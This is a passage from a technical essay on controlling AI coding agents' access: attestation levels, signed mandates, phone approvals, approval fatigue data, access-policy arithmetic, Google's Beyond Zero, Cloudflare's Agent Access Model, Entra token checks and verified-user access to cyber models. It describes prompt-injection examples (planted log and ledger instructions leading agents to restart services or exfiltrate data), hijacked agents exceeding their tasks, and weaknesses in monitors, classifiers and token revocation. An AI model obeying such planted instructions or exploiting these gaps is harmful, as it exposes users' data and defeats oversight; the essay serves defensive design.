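If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

Ganesan gives the example of a policy that "publishing requires AL2 and human approval". Suppose the agent has fixed the slow invoices by changing a shared code package, and is about to publish version 4.2.1 to a package registry. Its key is in the laptop's TPM, so it has AL2. The mandate permits publishing this package with approval. The authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone, the developer approves it with a fingerprint, and the registry accepts the request.

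A week later, the agent does similar work in an ordinary cloud container that reaches only AL1. This mandate's minimum is AL1, so the authenticator goes ahead and the developer approves version 4.2.2. The registry rejects the request at check 8 because its own policy requires AL2. The approval is genuine, but it isn't evidence of how well the agent's key is protected. If someone moved the agent back to the laptop and attached the old approval for 4.2.1, the request would fail at check 9 because that approval covers a different record.

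This is still a design, and Ganesan hasn't built a full authenticator or measured its speed or usability. The security argument is informal, though formal verification is planned. Its weakest part is probably the defence against malware in the same user account. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it launched, but most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. Ganesan's fallback is that malware can't forge a human approval for a high-risk action, so the defence depends heavily on how good those approvals are.

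### Approving from a phone

Ganesan's authenticator lets a developer approve a cloud agent's actions by phone, since the developer can't touch a security key on the server. The authenticator sends a summary to the phone, the developer signs with a passkey, and the signature is sent back and attached to the agent's request. The steps are the same if the agent runs on the developer's laptop.

The service then depends on the server and the phone for different things. The server's attestation shows where the agent's key is and, at AL3, what code is running around it. The phone must show the developer the right action and protect the approval key. The laptop where the developer typed the task matters much less, unless the developer also signed the mandate on it.

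Ganesan's assurance levels cover only the agent's side. The design recommends a passkey that can't leave the approver's device, but doesn't require one. A registry could therefore receive an AL3 request with a valid approval even though the approving passkey syncs through a cloud account that an attacker has taken over. A careful service would set a separate requirement for the approver's key and check it through passkey attestation at registration.

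The approval also depends on what the screen shows. An ordinary passkey prompt names a website but not the action behind the hash, so a web page or app has to display the action. If malware controls the page, it can display "publish 4.2.1" while sending the phone the hash of something else to sign. AP2 requires a "Trusted Surface" for the shopper's consent, and doesn't allow a language model to run it. Using a separate phone also helps when the agent is on a laptop, since an attacker would have to compromise two devices to change both the action and the display.

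Phone approval is already common in coding products. *Codex Remote GA* (2026), a guide from July, describes how developers can use the ChatGPT phone app to approve the actions of OpenAI's Codex on a Mac or Windows machine. Anthropic's phone app can likewise connect to Claude Code sessions in the cloud or on the user's own computer, but runs no code itself. These products let a person supervise an agent remotely, but a database still needs a signature it can check itself before it can rely on that person's approval.

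### An agent that works overnight

At six in the evening, the developer touches a security key, tells the agent to work through a list of slow queries, and goes home. The touch shows that somebody was at the laptop at six, but not that anyone was there ten minutes later. By three in the morning, this evidence is nine hours old. The login session may still be valid because the service allows long sessions, but the service has no new evidence about the developer.

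*Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) proposes hardware keys that work only while certain conditions hold. For an agent on the user's own machine, the conditions can include the user's verified presence. If a condition fails, for example because the user leaves, the machine can't produce the next signature, and nobody has to send a cancellation notice. The proposal is an individual draft from the security company WinMagic, not an adopted standard.

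The key signs only when a connection starts, so an agent that connected to the database at five past six could keep sending queries after the developer left. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues say that systems must not present proof from the start of a connection as evidence that the conditions still hold later. They suggest limiting how long a connection can last, sending a separate signal to close it, or both.

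Applied strictly, a presence condition would also stop the overnight job. The draft therefore allows the developer to grant permission in advance for a limited period, but says to keep it short and narrow because it is weaker than live proof. A signed mandate is a natural way to define this permission. For the slow queries, the mandate might let the agent read a test copy of the database and propose code changes until seven in the morning. It shouldn't include the developer's authority to delete rows, export customer data or change the production database. If the agent needs to do one of those things, it can leave a request for the morning and continue with other work, since a prompt sent to the developer's phone at three in the morning would go unanswered or be answered half asleep.

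Some companies already work roughly like this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that return finished code changes by morning for people to review. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the program normally prompts the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an unattended session shuts down instead, because no one is there to respond.

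An expiry time is a poor limit for an agent because agents work so fast. If the mandate allows queries that return up to 100 customer records each, an agent making one query a second could read 4.68 million records between six in the evening and seven in the morning. The mandate also needs a limit on the total, which Ganesan doesn't list among its contents. That limit has to hold even when several requests arrive at once. For payments, Blackburn and colleagues reserve part of the budget before each payment goes ahead, so two simultaneous payments can't spend the same money.

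The developer can find out in the morning what happened from the log that Ganesan's authenticator keeps. It writes a signed entry for every request it signs or refuses, and links each entry to the previous one by a hash. Services receive the latest hash with each request, so deleting an entry later leaves a detectable gap. Someone still has to read the log, and only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), all of whom use coding agents, reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

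### Approval fatigue

The main objection to approvals is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates are only limited evidence that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too.

An experiment that Anthropic described in August is much better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

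Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what such an approval is worth. If people approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a request is safe by

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

which is close to no evidence at all. The calculation mixes real use with an experiment, and the testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these prompts with its own classifier as the default.

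Developers' own accounts support this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to commands. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

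Mandates can reduce how often people are asked for approval by settling routine matters in advance, but only if people are willing to settle them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided every time.

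This was mostly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the excessive actions without interfering with the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The categories were broad and nothing real was at stake, so this isn't a general case against mandates, but it does show that a mandate full of actions marked "ask first" does little to limit an agent.

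A classifier can also reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. A signed mandate could help by recording what the user had agreed to, so the classifier wouldn't have to infer it.

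Another reply is to show people exactly what they are approving. Otherwise, the service could receive an approval for one action and carry out another. For a published package, the signed record should include a hash of the package's files as well as the version number, or malware could swap the files after the developer approves. The service must also recompute the hash from what it receives, as Blackburn and colleagues require for payments. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command even though they were shown the command itself.

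People may make better approval decisions when they see something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though no doubt many of those rejections are about design rather than danger. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands. So a prompt that reads "this version adds a script that runs on every customer's machine" is probably more useful than one that shows a command or a hash. Ganesan's design displays the exact action and limits approvals to those listed in the mandate, but Ganesan accepts that only user studies can show whether people will read the prompts.

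Companies can also reserve approvals for steps that nobody can undo. People already make some such distinction, since 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the invoice agent, the steps that need approval should include exporting the customer table, because nobody can retract the exported copy, even though the database itself is unchanged.

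None of these studies tested people who see only one or two prompts a day, so nobody knows how much better they would do. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, which suggests that tiredness is only part of the problem. If the agent doesn't need to export the customer table, leaving exports out of its mandate is safer than asking the developer to approve them.

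## How evidence about person and device changes a decision

For a single request, the broker in front of the database may hold a passkey login, an attestation from the laptop, a delegated token and a signed mandate. It still needs a rule for turning them into an answer. As a function, the access decision is

decision = *f*(person, device, agent, action, resource)

The broker relies on evidence about the person, device and agent, and that evidence can be wrong. It usually knows the action and the resource from the request itself, such as deleting rows from the invoices table. Because the broker is much less certain about who is asking than about what they want, a good rule lets its knowledge of the request make up for doubts about who is asking.

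### Three ways to use the evidence

The simplest rule is to require evidence. The broker grants a request if the developer logged in with a passkey and the laptop passed attestation, and refuses it otherwise. Anyone can read such a rule, test it, and explain to a developer why it blocked them. But it is crude, because a developer whose laptop missed one update loses access to the list of product names as well as the customer table, and every request that passes gets the same access.

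A risk score is more flexible because the service weights each signal, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. A fresh touch on a security key can then make up for an old posture report. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They suggest that few organisations adopted it because conventional rules worked well enough for people. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also proposes a composite score for agents instead of a yes or no.

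When signals are added into a single score, several weak reassurances can outweigh one serious warning. A request from the usual office, at the usual hour and under the usual account might score well enough to offset a failed attestation, even though malware on the developer's laptop would produce the same three reassuring signals. The weights are also hard to justify, and it is hard to tell a blocked developer which signals mattered.

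Du and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping hard limits outside the score. Their system, RATION, monitors an agent's tool calls throughout a task. A language model first extracts hard limits from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment. It also matches the request to a category of past tasks, which supplies thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. Ordinary code then blocks any call that breaks a hard limit. If a count exceeds its threshold, the code holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

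Counting across a whole task catches some attacks that no single call would reveal. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a planted log entry causes an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, but doing so over and over keeps it offline. On DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks they used, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the number of tasks that agents completed.

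That is a real improvement, but one attack in six still succeeds. Each threshold also rises by half after an intervention, so an agent that persists through six interventions has about 11 times its original allowance. RATION offers no protection against a thief who has taken over the developer's account, because it assumes that the user's request is genuine. That protection has to come from evidence about the person and device.

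The remaining rule uses evidence as a ceiling on what the service can grant. It adds one more set to the rule for mandates:

*a* ∈ *S*(developer) ∩ *M*(agent) ∩ *C*(evidence)

As before, *S* is what the developer may do and *M* is what the mandate permits. *C* is the set of actions that the current evidence justifies. A bad posture report might shrink *C* to reading test data, and a good one would restore it. No evidence can let the agent take an action that isn't in both *S* and *M*.

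*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes counting evidence only if it is both valid and applicable to the present situation. For example, an attestation of the developer's laptop no longer applies once the agent moves to a cloud server, even if the signature is valid. Shajari's own example is a trading agent that has passed its tests under certain assumptions about the market. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent loses its authority to trade alone, even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed. Shajari has tested the design only on trading, with a simulated broker.

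An access ceiling is a list of requirements, one for each action. It is probably the best default for evidence about people and devices, because weak evidence leads to less access instead of none. A service can still use a risk score to lower the ceiling when an agent behaves oddly.

### Missing, stale and failed evidence

The log entry "device not verified" could mean that the evidence failed, that it was too old, or that none arrived. Each case calls for a different response.

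Evidence fails when the verifier receives it and finds something wrong, such as an unapproved boot loader or a revoked key. A failure counts against the request, but less heavily if legitimate laptops often fail the same check.

Evidence is stale if it passed its check too long ago, and the easiest response is to ask for a new report. The age limit depends on the fact being checked, because a laptop's software changes but its serial number doesn't. As an invented example, if one clean laptop in 1,000 picks up malware each day, a clean report would be wrong for about 0.03% of laptops after eight hours and about 2% after 21 days. These figures assume that the report would have detected the malware, which start-up measurements usually wouldn't.

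Missing evidence is the hardest to handle. If an agent runs in a cloud service that never produces device evidence, legitimate and fraudulent requests both arrive without it, so its absence doesn't help tell them apart. If a company laptop has attested every morning for a year and suddenly stops, the absence is suspicious. A thief whose own PC would fail attestation can also choose to send nothing, and will do so if the service treats missing evidence more leniently than failed evidence.

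A service should give an agent the same restricted access whether its device's attestation report is missing or failed, unless the service's own records show that the agent has no device that could attest. It shouldn't rely on the agent's claim that it has no such device. The service can retry automatically if the report is missing and investigate if it failed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

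Suppose that one in 1,000 requests under the developer's name comes from a thief. Attestation passes for 99% of genuine requests and for 5% of the thief's, because some thieves work through a company laptop. These numbers, and all the costs below, are invented. By Bayes' rule,

P(thief | pass) = (0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00005

P(thief | fail) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

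The chance that the request comes from a thief is about 1 in 19,800 after a pass and about 8.7% after a failure. Even after a failure, the request is more than ten times as likely to be genuine as not.

It may still be right to refuse. If a thief with production access could cause a loss of $200,000, allowing the request has an expected loss of about $10 after a pass and about $17,400 after a failure. To choose an answer, the company also needs to know what the alternatives cost. Suppose that:

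- refusing a genuine request costs $300 in lost work
- a step-up check costs $1 of the developer's time and stops 98% of thieves
- a thief who reads the list of product names does $100 of damage

The expected cost of each answer is then:

| Request | Attestation | Allow | Step-up check | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read product names | Pass | Under $0.01 | $1.00 | $300 |
| Read product names | Fail | $9 | $1.20 | $274 |
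| Production access | Pass | $10 | $1.20 | $300 |
| Production access | Fail | $17,400 | $348 | $274 |

For the product names, allowing the request after a pass and asking for a step-up check after a failure gives the lowest expected loss. For production access, even a pass justifies a step-up check, and a failure justifies a refusal.

The last of these results is close, because refusing is better only if more than about 1.6% of thieves get past the step-up check, and the assumed share is 2%. The real share could easily be much higher, because the check and the attestation aren't independent. A key touch works best against a distant thief with a stolen password. If the attestation failed because of malware on the developer's own laptop, the developer may well touch the key for a request that looks like their own.

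The results also depend heavily on how common thieves are. If only one request in 100,000 came from a thief, the chance that a request with a failed attestation came from one would be about 0.1%, and the expected loss from allowing production access would be about $190. A step-up check would then cost less than $5 and be the best choice. Companies can't measure the rate of thieves well, since successful thieves try not to be noticed, so it makes sense to test a policy against several guesses of that rate.

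### A policy for the invoice agent

Suppose the developer has logged in with a passkey and that a managed laptop, if there is one, has passed attestation. The company could then write this policy for the coding agent:

| Device | Operator | Read the invoices table | Delete rows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | Present | Allow for 15 minutes | Ask the developer to approve the exact deletion |
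| Managed | Absent | Allow within a signed mandate that caps the total number of rows | Hold until the developer is back |
| Personal | Present | Ask for a key touch, then allow a copy without customers' names | Refuse |
| Personal | Absent | Refuse, but allow test data under a mandate | Refuse |

On the managed laptop, the operator's presence matters most for deletions, because somebody has to approve them. On the personal laptop, presence isn't enough to allow a deletion. The company knows little about that machine, and malware on it could show the developer one deletion and submit another. Switching to the managed laptop is worth the few minutes it would take the developer, because a deletion may be impossible to undo.

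This policy has a large gap, though. It lets any developer with the right permissions read the invoices table, even if their work doesn't involve invoices.

### Beyond Zero

Google's Beyond Zero, published in May 2026, checks whether a request makes sense for the person's work. It makes a separate decision for each action on each resource, and prepares most of the background information in advance because an AI model doesn't have time to reason about every request as it arrives.

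The background covers people and agents, data, and work. For people and agents, it includes their role and team and, for an agent, the human who controls it. For data, it includes AI estimates of how sensitive each document is. For work, Google combines current assignments with records of what people usually open and share. Fixed policies, which Valente and Zalewski call the "floor", apply to every request. A reasoning engine also looks for unusual or risky behaviour and adds further checks. Google calls this the "ceiling", a different use of the word from the limit *C* above.

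The engine allows a request, denies it or issues a challenge. A challenge may be a written justification, a key touch, a selfie or a manager's approval. "Containments", used in more serious cases, remove some or all of a person's access. Some end when the person passes a challenge, and others last until the security team has interviewed the person and their manager.

In the SalesGenie example, the valid identities and machine certificates satisfy a BeyondCorp check but are not enough for Beyond Zero, which also uses information about the work and recent activity of the person who prompted the sales agent. That person works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other things unrelated to that work. The agent tries to open a "Highly Confidential" planning document. A fixed policy requires a matching work assignment for documents of that class, and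 this person doesn't have one.

The person must therefore confirm that they intended the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it. If a hidden instruction has hijacked the agent, the person can say that they never asked for the document. If the person is misbehaving, they will confirm the request, but the document's owners can still refuse it. In the example, the person does not meet these challenges, and the system cuts off their access after a slower analysis of recent activity.

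The best argument for Beyond Zero is that nobody can list every inappropriate request in advance. A thief with a contractor's stolen password may pass the login but still be detected by opening documents unrelated to the contractor's project. Because the system challenges only unusual requests, employees should also see few prompts, which matters because people approve prompts so readily.

Its weakness is that a harmful request can look normal. An agent working on slow invoices has good reason to read invoices, so a hijacked agent that copies them may fit the developer's assignment. Valente and Zalewski also suggest that a mature system could skip the key touch when the same person shows up at the same hour in the same location. An agent hijacked on that person's laptop would meet those conditions.

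There is little public evidence of how well the design works. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) mention "early internal prototypes and deployments" at Google that have improved the detection of access abuse. They give no figures, and in particular no rate of false alarms, which would determine whether employees could tolerate the design.

### The Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published in 2026 by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, instead proposes reducing what each agent can do, "so there is less to judge in the first place."

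Someone defines a template for each kind of task, such as reading three tables and posting to one channel. When a task starts, the system takes only what the template, the person's authority and the agent service's authority all permit, and then applies the data owner's rules. If *C*₀ is the result and *C*ₙ is what the agent may still do after *n* restrictions, then

*C*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ₙ

so access can shrink during the task but never grow. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet. If the agent needs something more, a new task has to start with its own authorisation.

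Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts every night:

1. The agent starts with ten minutes of access. It can fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team's channel.
2. It fetches the report. Company policy treats the report as protected, so the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, holds it back for a moment.
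3. The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk. Every enforcement point has to confirm the change before the harness releases the report.
4. The agent reads the report and the ledgers. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to do so. The harness blocks the support case, and the network separately blocks any direct connection to the processor.

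The summary can't easily carry the data out either, because its fixed format holds only statuses and totals, with no free text.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it worked in the example even though the agent obeyed the attacker. It didn't need a second AI model to spot the trick or a tired employee to reject an approval request. People approve templates and a few risky actions that a template already names, so they make fewer decisions and have more reason to read each one.

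Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak if an approved destination is compromised, if the output format is too loose, or if the agent bypasses the harness and the network controls. It also acknowledges that broad restrictions will block legitimate work until the company refines its templates. Agents that serve several people are harder to secure. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent in their shared channel can leak the figures by using something it read for Alice to answer Bob. Silverlock identifies no widely deployed system that fully solves this problem.

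Silverlock points out that the two models can work together, with Google's engine evaluating the requests that Cloudflare's limits still allow. They differ in how they handle requests that nobody foresaw. Such a request fails under the Agent Access Model, while Beyond Zero may refer it to someone who knows whether it is reasonable. A template suits a nightly reconciliation, which needs the same few things every time. It suits the search for the cause of slow invoices less well, because the developer can't say which tables matter until the agent has looked at some of them. A tight template would keep interrupting that search, and loosening it enough to prevent this would give up much of the protection.

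The sources also differ over how much to rely on inferred intent. Silverlock warns that an attacker can use the same text to mislead the agent and to distort the intent inferred from it. This warning applies more to an agent's account of its own plan than to facts that Google takes from staff records, such as the SalesGenie user's assignment.

The approaches also differ on whether an agent can regain access during a task. The Trust Ratchet doesn't allow it, while Google can lift a restriction after a successful challenge, and Shajari lets an agent regain authority when evidence improves. The right choice depends on why the agent lost access. If the agent has read customers' records, touching a security key doesn't remove them from its memory, so the restriction should stay. If the laptop missed an update, installing it solves the problem, and there is no reason to make the developer start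 again.

Cloudflare's model would be hard to apply in full on the developer's laptop, because an agent that can run any command can bypass a harness in many ways. Silverlock recommends starting with one narrow agent, such as the nightly reconciliation job.

### Agents without device or login signals

Companies that buy access controls instead of designing their own may use Microsoft Entra, which manages logins and issues access tokens. Its Conditional Access feature applies "if this, then that" rules before Entra issues a token, so it mostly treats evidence as a requirement. But Microsoft notes that agents usually can't supply the signals these rules were built around: multifactor authentication (a login with at least two kinds of proof), the state of a managed device, and location.

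What Entra can check depends on whose identity the agent uses. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* and its related guides describe three cases:

| The agent acts | Entra applies rules for | Evidence it can require | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | Multifactor authentication, a compliant device | Grant if the requirements are met, or block |
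| Under its own agent identity | The agent identity | None, but it can use the agent's risk level | Block, if a rule applies |
| Through its own user account | That account | A compliant device, if the agent runs on one | Grant if the device is compliant, or block |

The coding agent on the laptop belongs in the first row if Entra protects the database. The company can require the developer to log in with strong authentication on a compliant laptop before the agent gets a token. However, these rules target the developer, not the agent's identity, so the company can't use them to set stricter requirements for the agent than for the developer.

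The second row covers an agent that runs in the cloud under its own identity, with no laptop to check and nobody to answer a prompt. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* says that the only control is to block the agent, because it has no interactive session. A rule that required a compliant device would block it permanently, "with no path to remediation", since it can't acquire a device. A company can instead run the agent on a managed virtual PC in Microsoft's cloud, as in the third row, and check that machine, but this gives no evidence about the laptop of whoever set the agent up.

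If no policy applies, Entra grants every token request from an agent. Microsoft describes how to reverse this default with a rule that blocks all agent identities except those the company has approved. Administrators can record the approval as a label such as "Finance_Approved" and write rules that match agents to resources by label. Such a label is a declaration in the sense used earlier. It shows that someone in the company once reviewed the agent, and it doesn't change if an attacker later takes the agent over.

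Entra raises an agent's risk level if the agent opens unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often, repeatedly fails to get access, or acts for a user whose own account looks compromised. But Microsoft lists all of these detections as "offline", meaning Entra makes them after the event. A company can block a high-risk agent's next token, but the request that triggered the detection has probably already succeeded. If the company hasn't written a rule to block risky agents, Entra records the risk and keeps issuing tokens.

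None of this applies if the agent uses an API key, because the request then never passes through Entra and there is no policy check.

### Changing access in the middle of a task

Entra makes its decision when it issues or renews a token, but the laptop may fail a check ten minutes later. Microsoft tried making tokens expire sooner and found that this made services less reliable without removing the risk.

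The alternative is for systems to notify each other when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common set of messages for this. They report that a session has ended, a credential has changed, or a device's compliance has changed, with "compliant" or "not-compliant" as the old and new values. Others report a change in someone's risk level or in how strongly they have logged in. The database's broker could subscribe to these messages and reduce the agent's access as soon as the laptop fell out of compliance. It could also restore access after a reassuring change, such as a fresh login with a security key. CAEP standardises the messages but lets each recipient decide how to respond.

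Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, works like this:

1. An administrator revokes the developer's sessions, and Entra notifies the service that the agent is using.
2. The agent makes its next request with a token that hasn't expired. The service rejects it and sends back a "claims challenge", which directs the agent's software to get a new token.
3. Entra checks all its conditions again and asks the developer to log in.

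If the developer is asleep, the agent has to stop, which is usually the right result.

The security company ERNW tested this in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) and found that only 33 of 740 Microsoft resources supported it. Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Azure Storage were among those that showed no sign of support. Where it worked, SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Changes in network location took effect immediately in every test. The times are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

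In five minutes, an agent that reads 100 customer records a second could copy another 30,000.

ERNW also found that the software requesting a token chooses whether continuous evaluation applies to that token. A thief who has stolen a refresh token that isn't tied to a device can therefore ask for an ordinary access token, which typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes and isn't affected by the notices. Tokens that do use continuous evaluation can last up to 28 hours, because a notice is supposed to cancel them if anything goes wrong. The longer lifetime is a drawback when the relevant event doesn't trigger a notice. Microsoft's critical events include a disabled account, a changed password and a high-risk user, but not a laptop that has stopped being compliant, even though CAEP has a message for that. ERNW recommends a setting that forces regular sign-ins, which brings the 28-hour tokens back to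 the ordinary lifetime.

Agents with their own identities have even less coverage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists support for only one service, Microsoft Graph, and three events: the identity is disabled, deleted, or rated high risk by Entra.

Notices between different companies' products may take longer to become dependable. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out what products must do to exchange them. The July draft covers ended sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but a product need support only one of these to conform. A laptop management system that reports only compliance and a database broker that accepts only notices of ended sessions could both conform and still be unable to exchange any notices. In September the working group postponed the final vote so it could revise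 the draft (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

Even a prompt notice that the laptop has failed a check may not reach every agent working on the task. If the coding agent has passed a query to a specialist database agent running elsewhere, that agent's own token may remain valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which addresses such chains of agents, acknowledges that an ordinary policy engine could take the coding agent's condition into account if given that information. The engine would still need a model of which earlier agents matter to a request and how a problem with one of them should limit later agents.

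Queued requests need their own check. Suppose the broker approves a large deletion at ten o'clock, to run at noon, and the laptop fails attestation at eleven. A program working through the queue might still treat the deletion as approved and run it. Shajari's solution is to give each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. The deletion is approved under epoch 41. When the failed attestation reduces the agent's authority, the current epoch becomes 42. At noon the enforcement point compares the two numbers, rejects the deletion, and requires a new decision based on what the company now knows about the laptop. This comparison has to happen where the rows would be deleted, because a check at the front of the queue could be out of date by the time the database acts.

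## Access to restricted AI models for verified users

Besides data or code that another system guards, the agent may need something from the AI model itself. Suppose the agent working on the slow invoices finds that the company's web server uses a library with a published security flaw. The developer installs the patch, then asks the agent to write a program that exploits the flaw, to confirm that the attack now fails. This is ordinary defensive work, but the same program would break into any server still running the unpatched library.

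The company that runs the model now decides whether to grant access, with less information than a database has when it receives a request to delete rows. The database can identify exactly which rows are at stake, while the AI company has only the developer's words, which an attacker could also type. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a repair or a break-in, and nobody has verified that the code belongs to the person asking. If attackers and defenders phrase their requests alike, the wording barely changes the odds that a request is legitimate, so the company has to look for evidence about the person instead.

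A company that cannot verify its users has to treat everyone with the same caution. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for users they have verified.

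Classifiers separate from the main model screen requests and can block an exchange before it finishes. The main model is also trained to refuse some requests itself. A company can switch off a classifier for a single account, but the trained refusals are part of the model, so removing most of them usually means giving verified users a different model.

### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

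OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. At the end of April OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request much like the developer's, asking for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a web framework. At the default level, the system flagged the chat or the model offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration but declined to try the exploit on a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber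 tried it. The prompt named the website but included no proof that the user had permission to test it, so OpenAI's approval of the account took the place of that proof.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers under Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for work that more closely resembles an attacker's, such as authorised penetration testing, and also provides access to models trained for cybersecurity.

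OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as finding ways to bypass a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Since Blue removes the system-level safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol's own training must account for nearly all of its refusals in this test. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work, its intended use.

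By the end of November, the tiers changed the following for each model, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Not approved, or Daybreak off | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
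| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Only organisations can apply for Red, so a freelance researcher gets no relaxation on GPT-6.2 Astra, even after showing a passport and using a hardware key. For its newest models, OpenAI wants an organisation behind the verified person.

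After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for the right people or projects. In the Codex app, it is off by default, so the user also has to switch it on. This is a good design because a verified developer's routine work stays under the standard safeguards. However, it mainly prevents accidents. In OpenAI's programming interface (API), the setting is a field in the request, so a thief with an enabled project's key could set it too.

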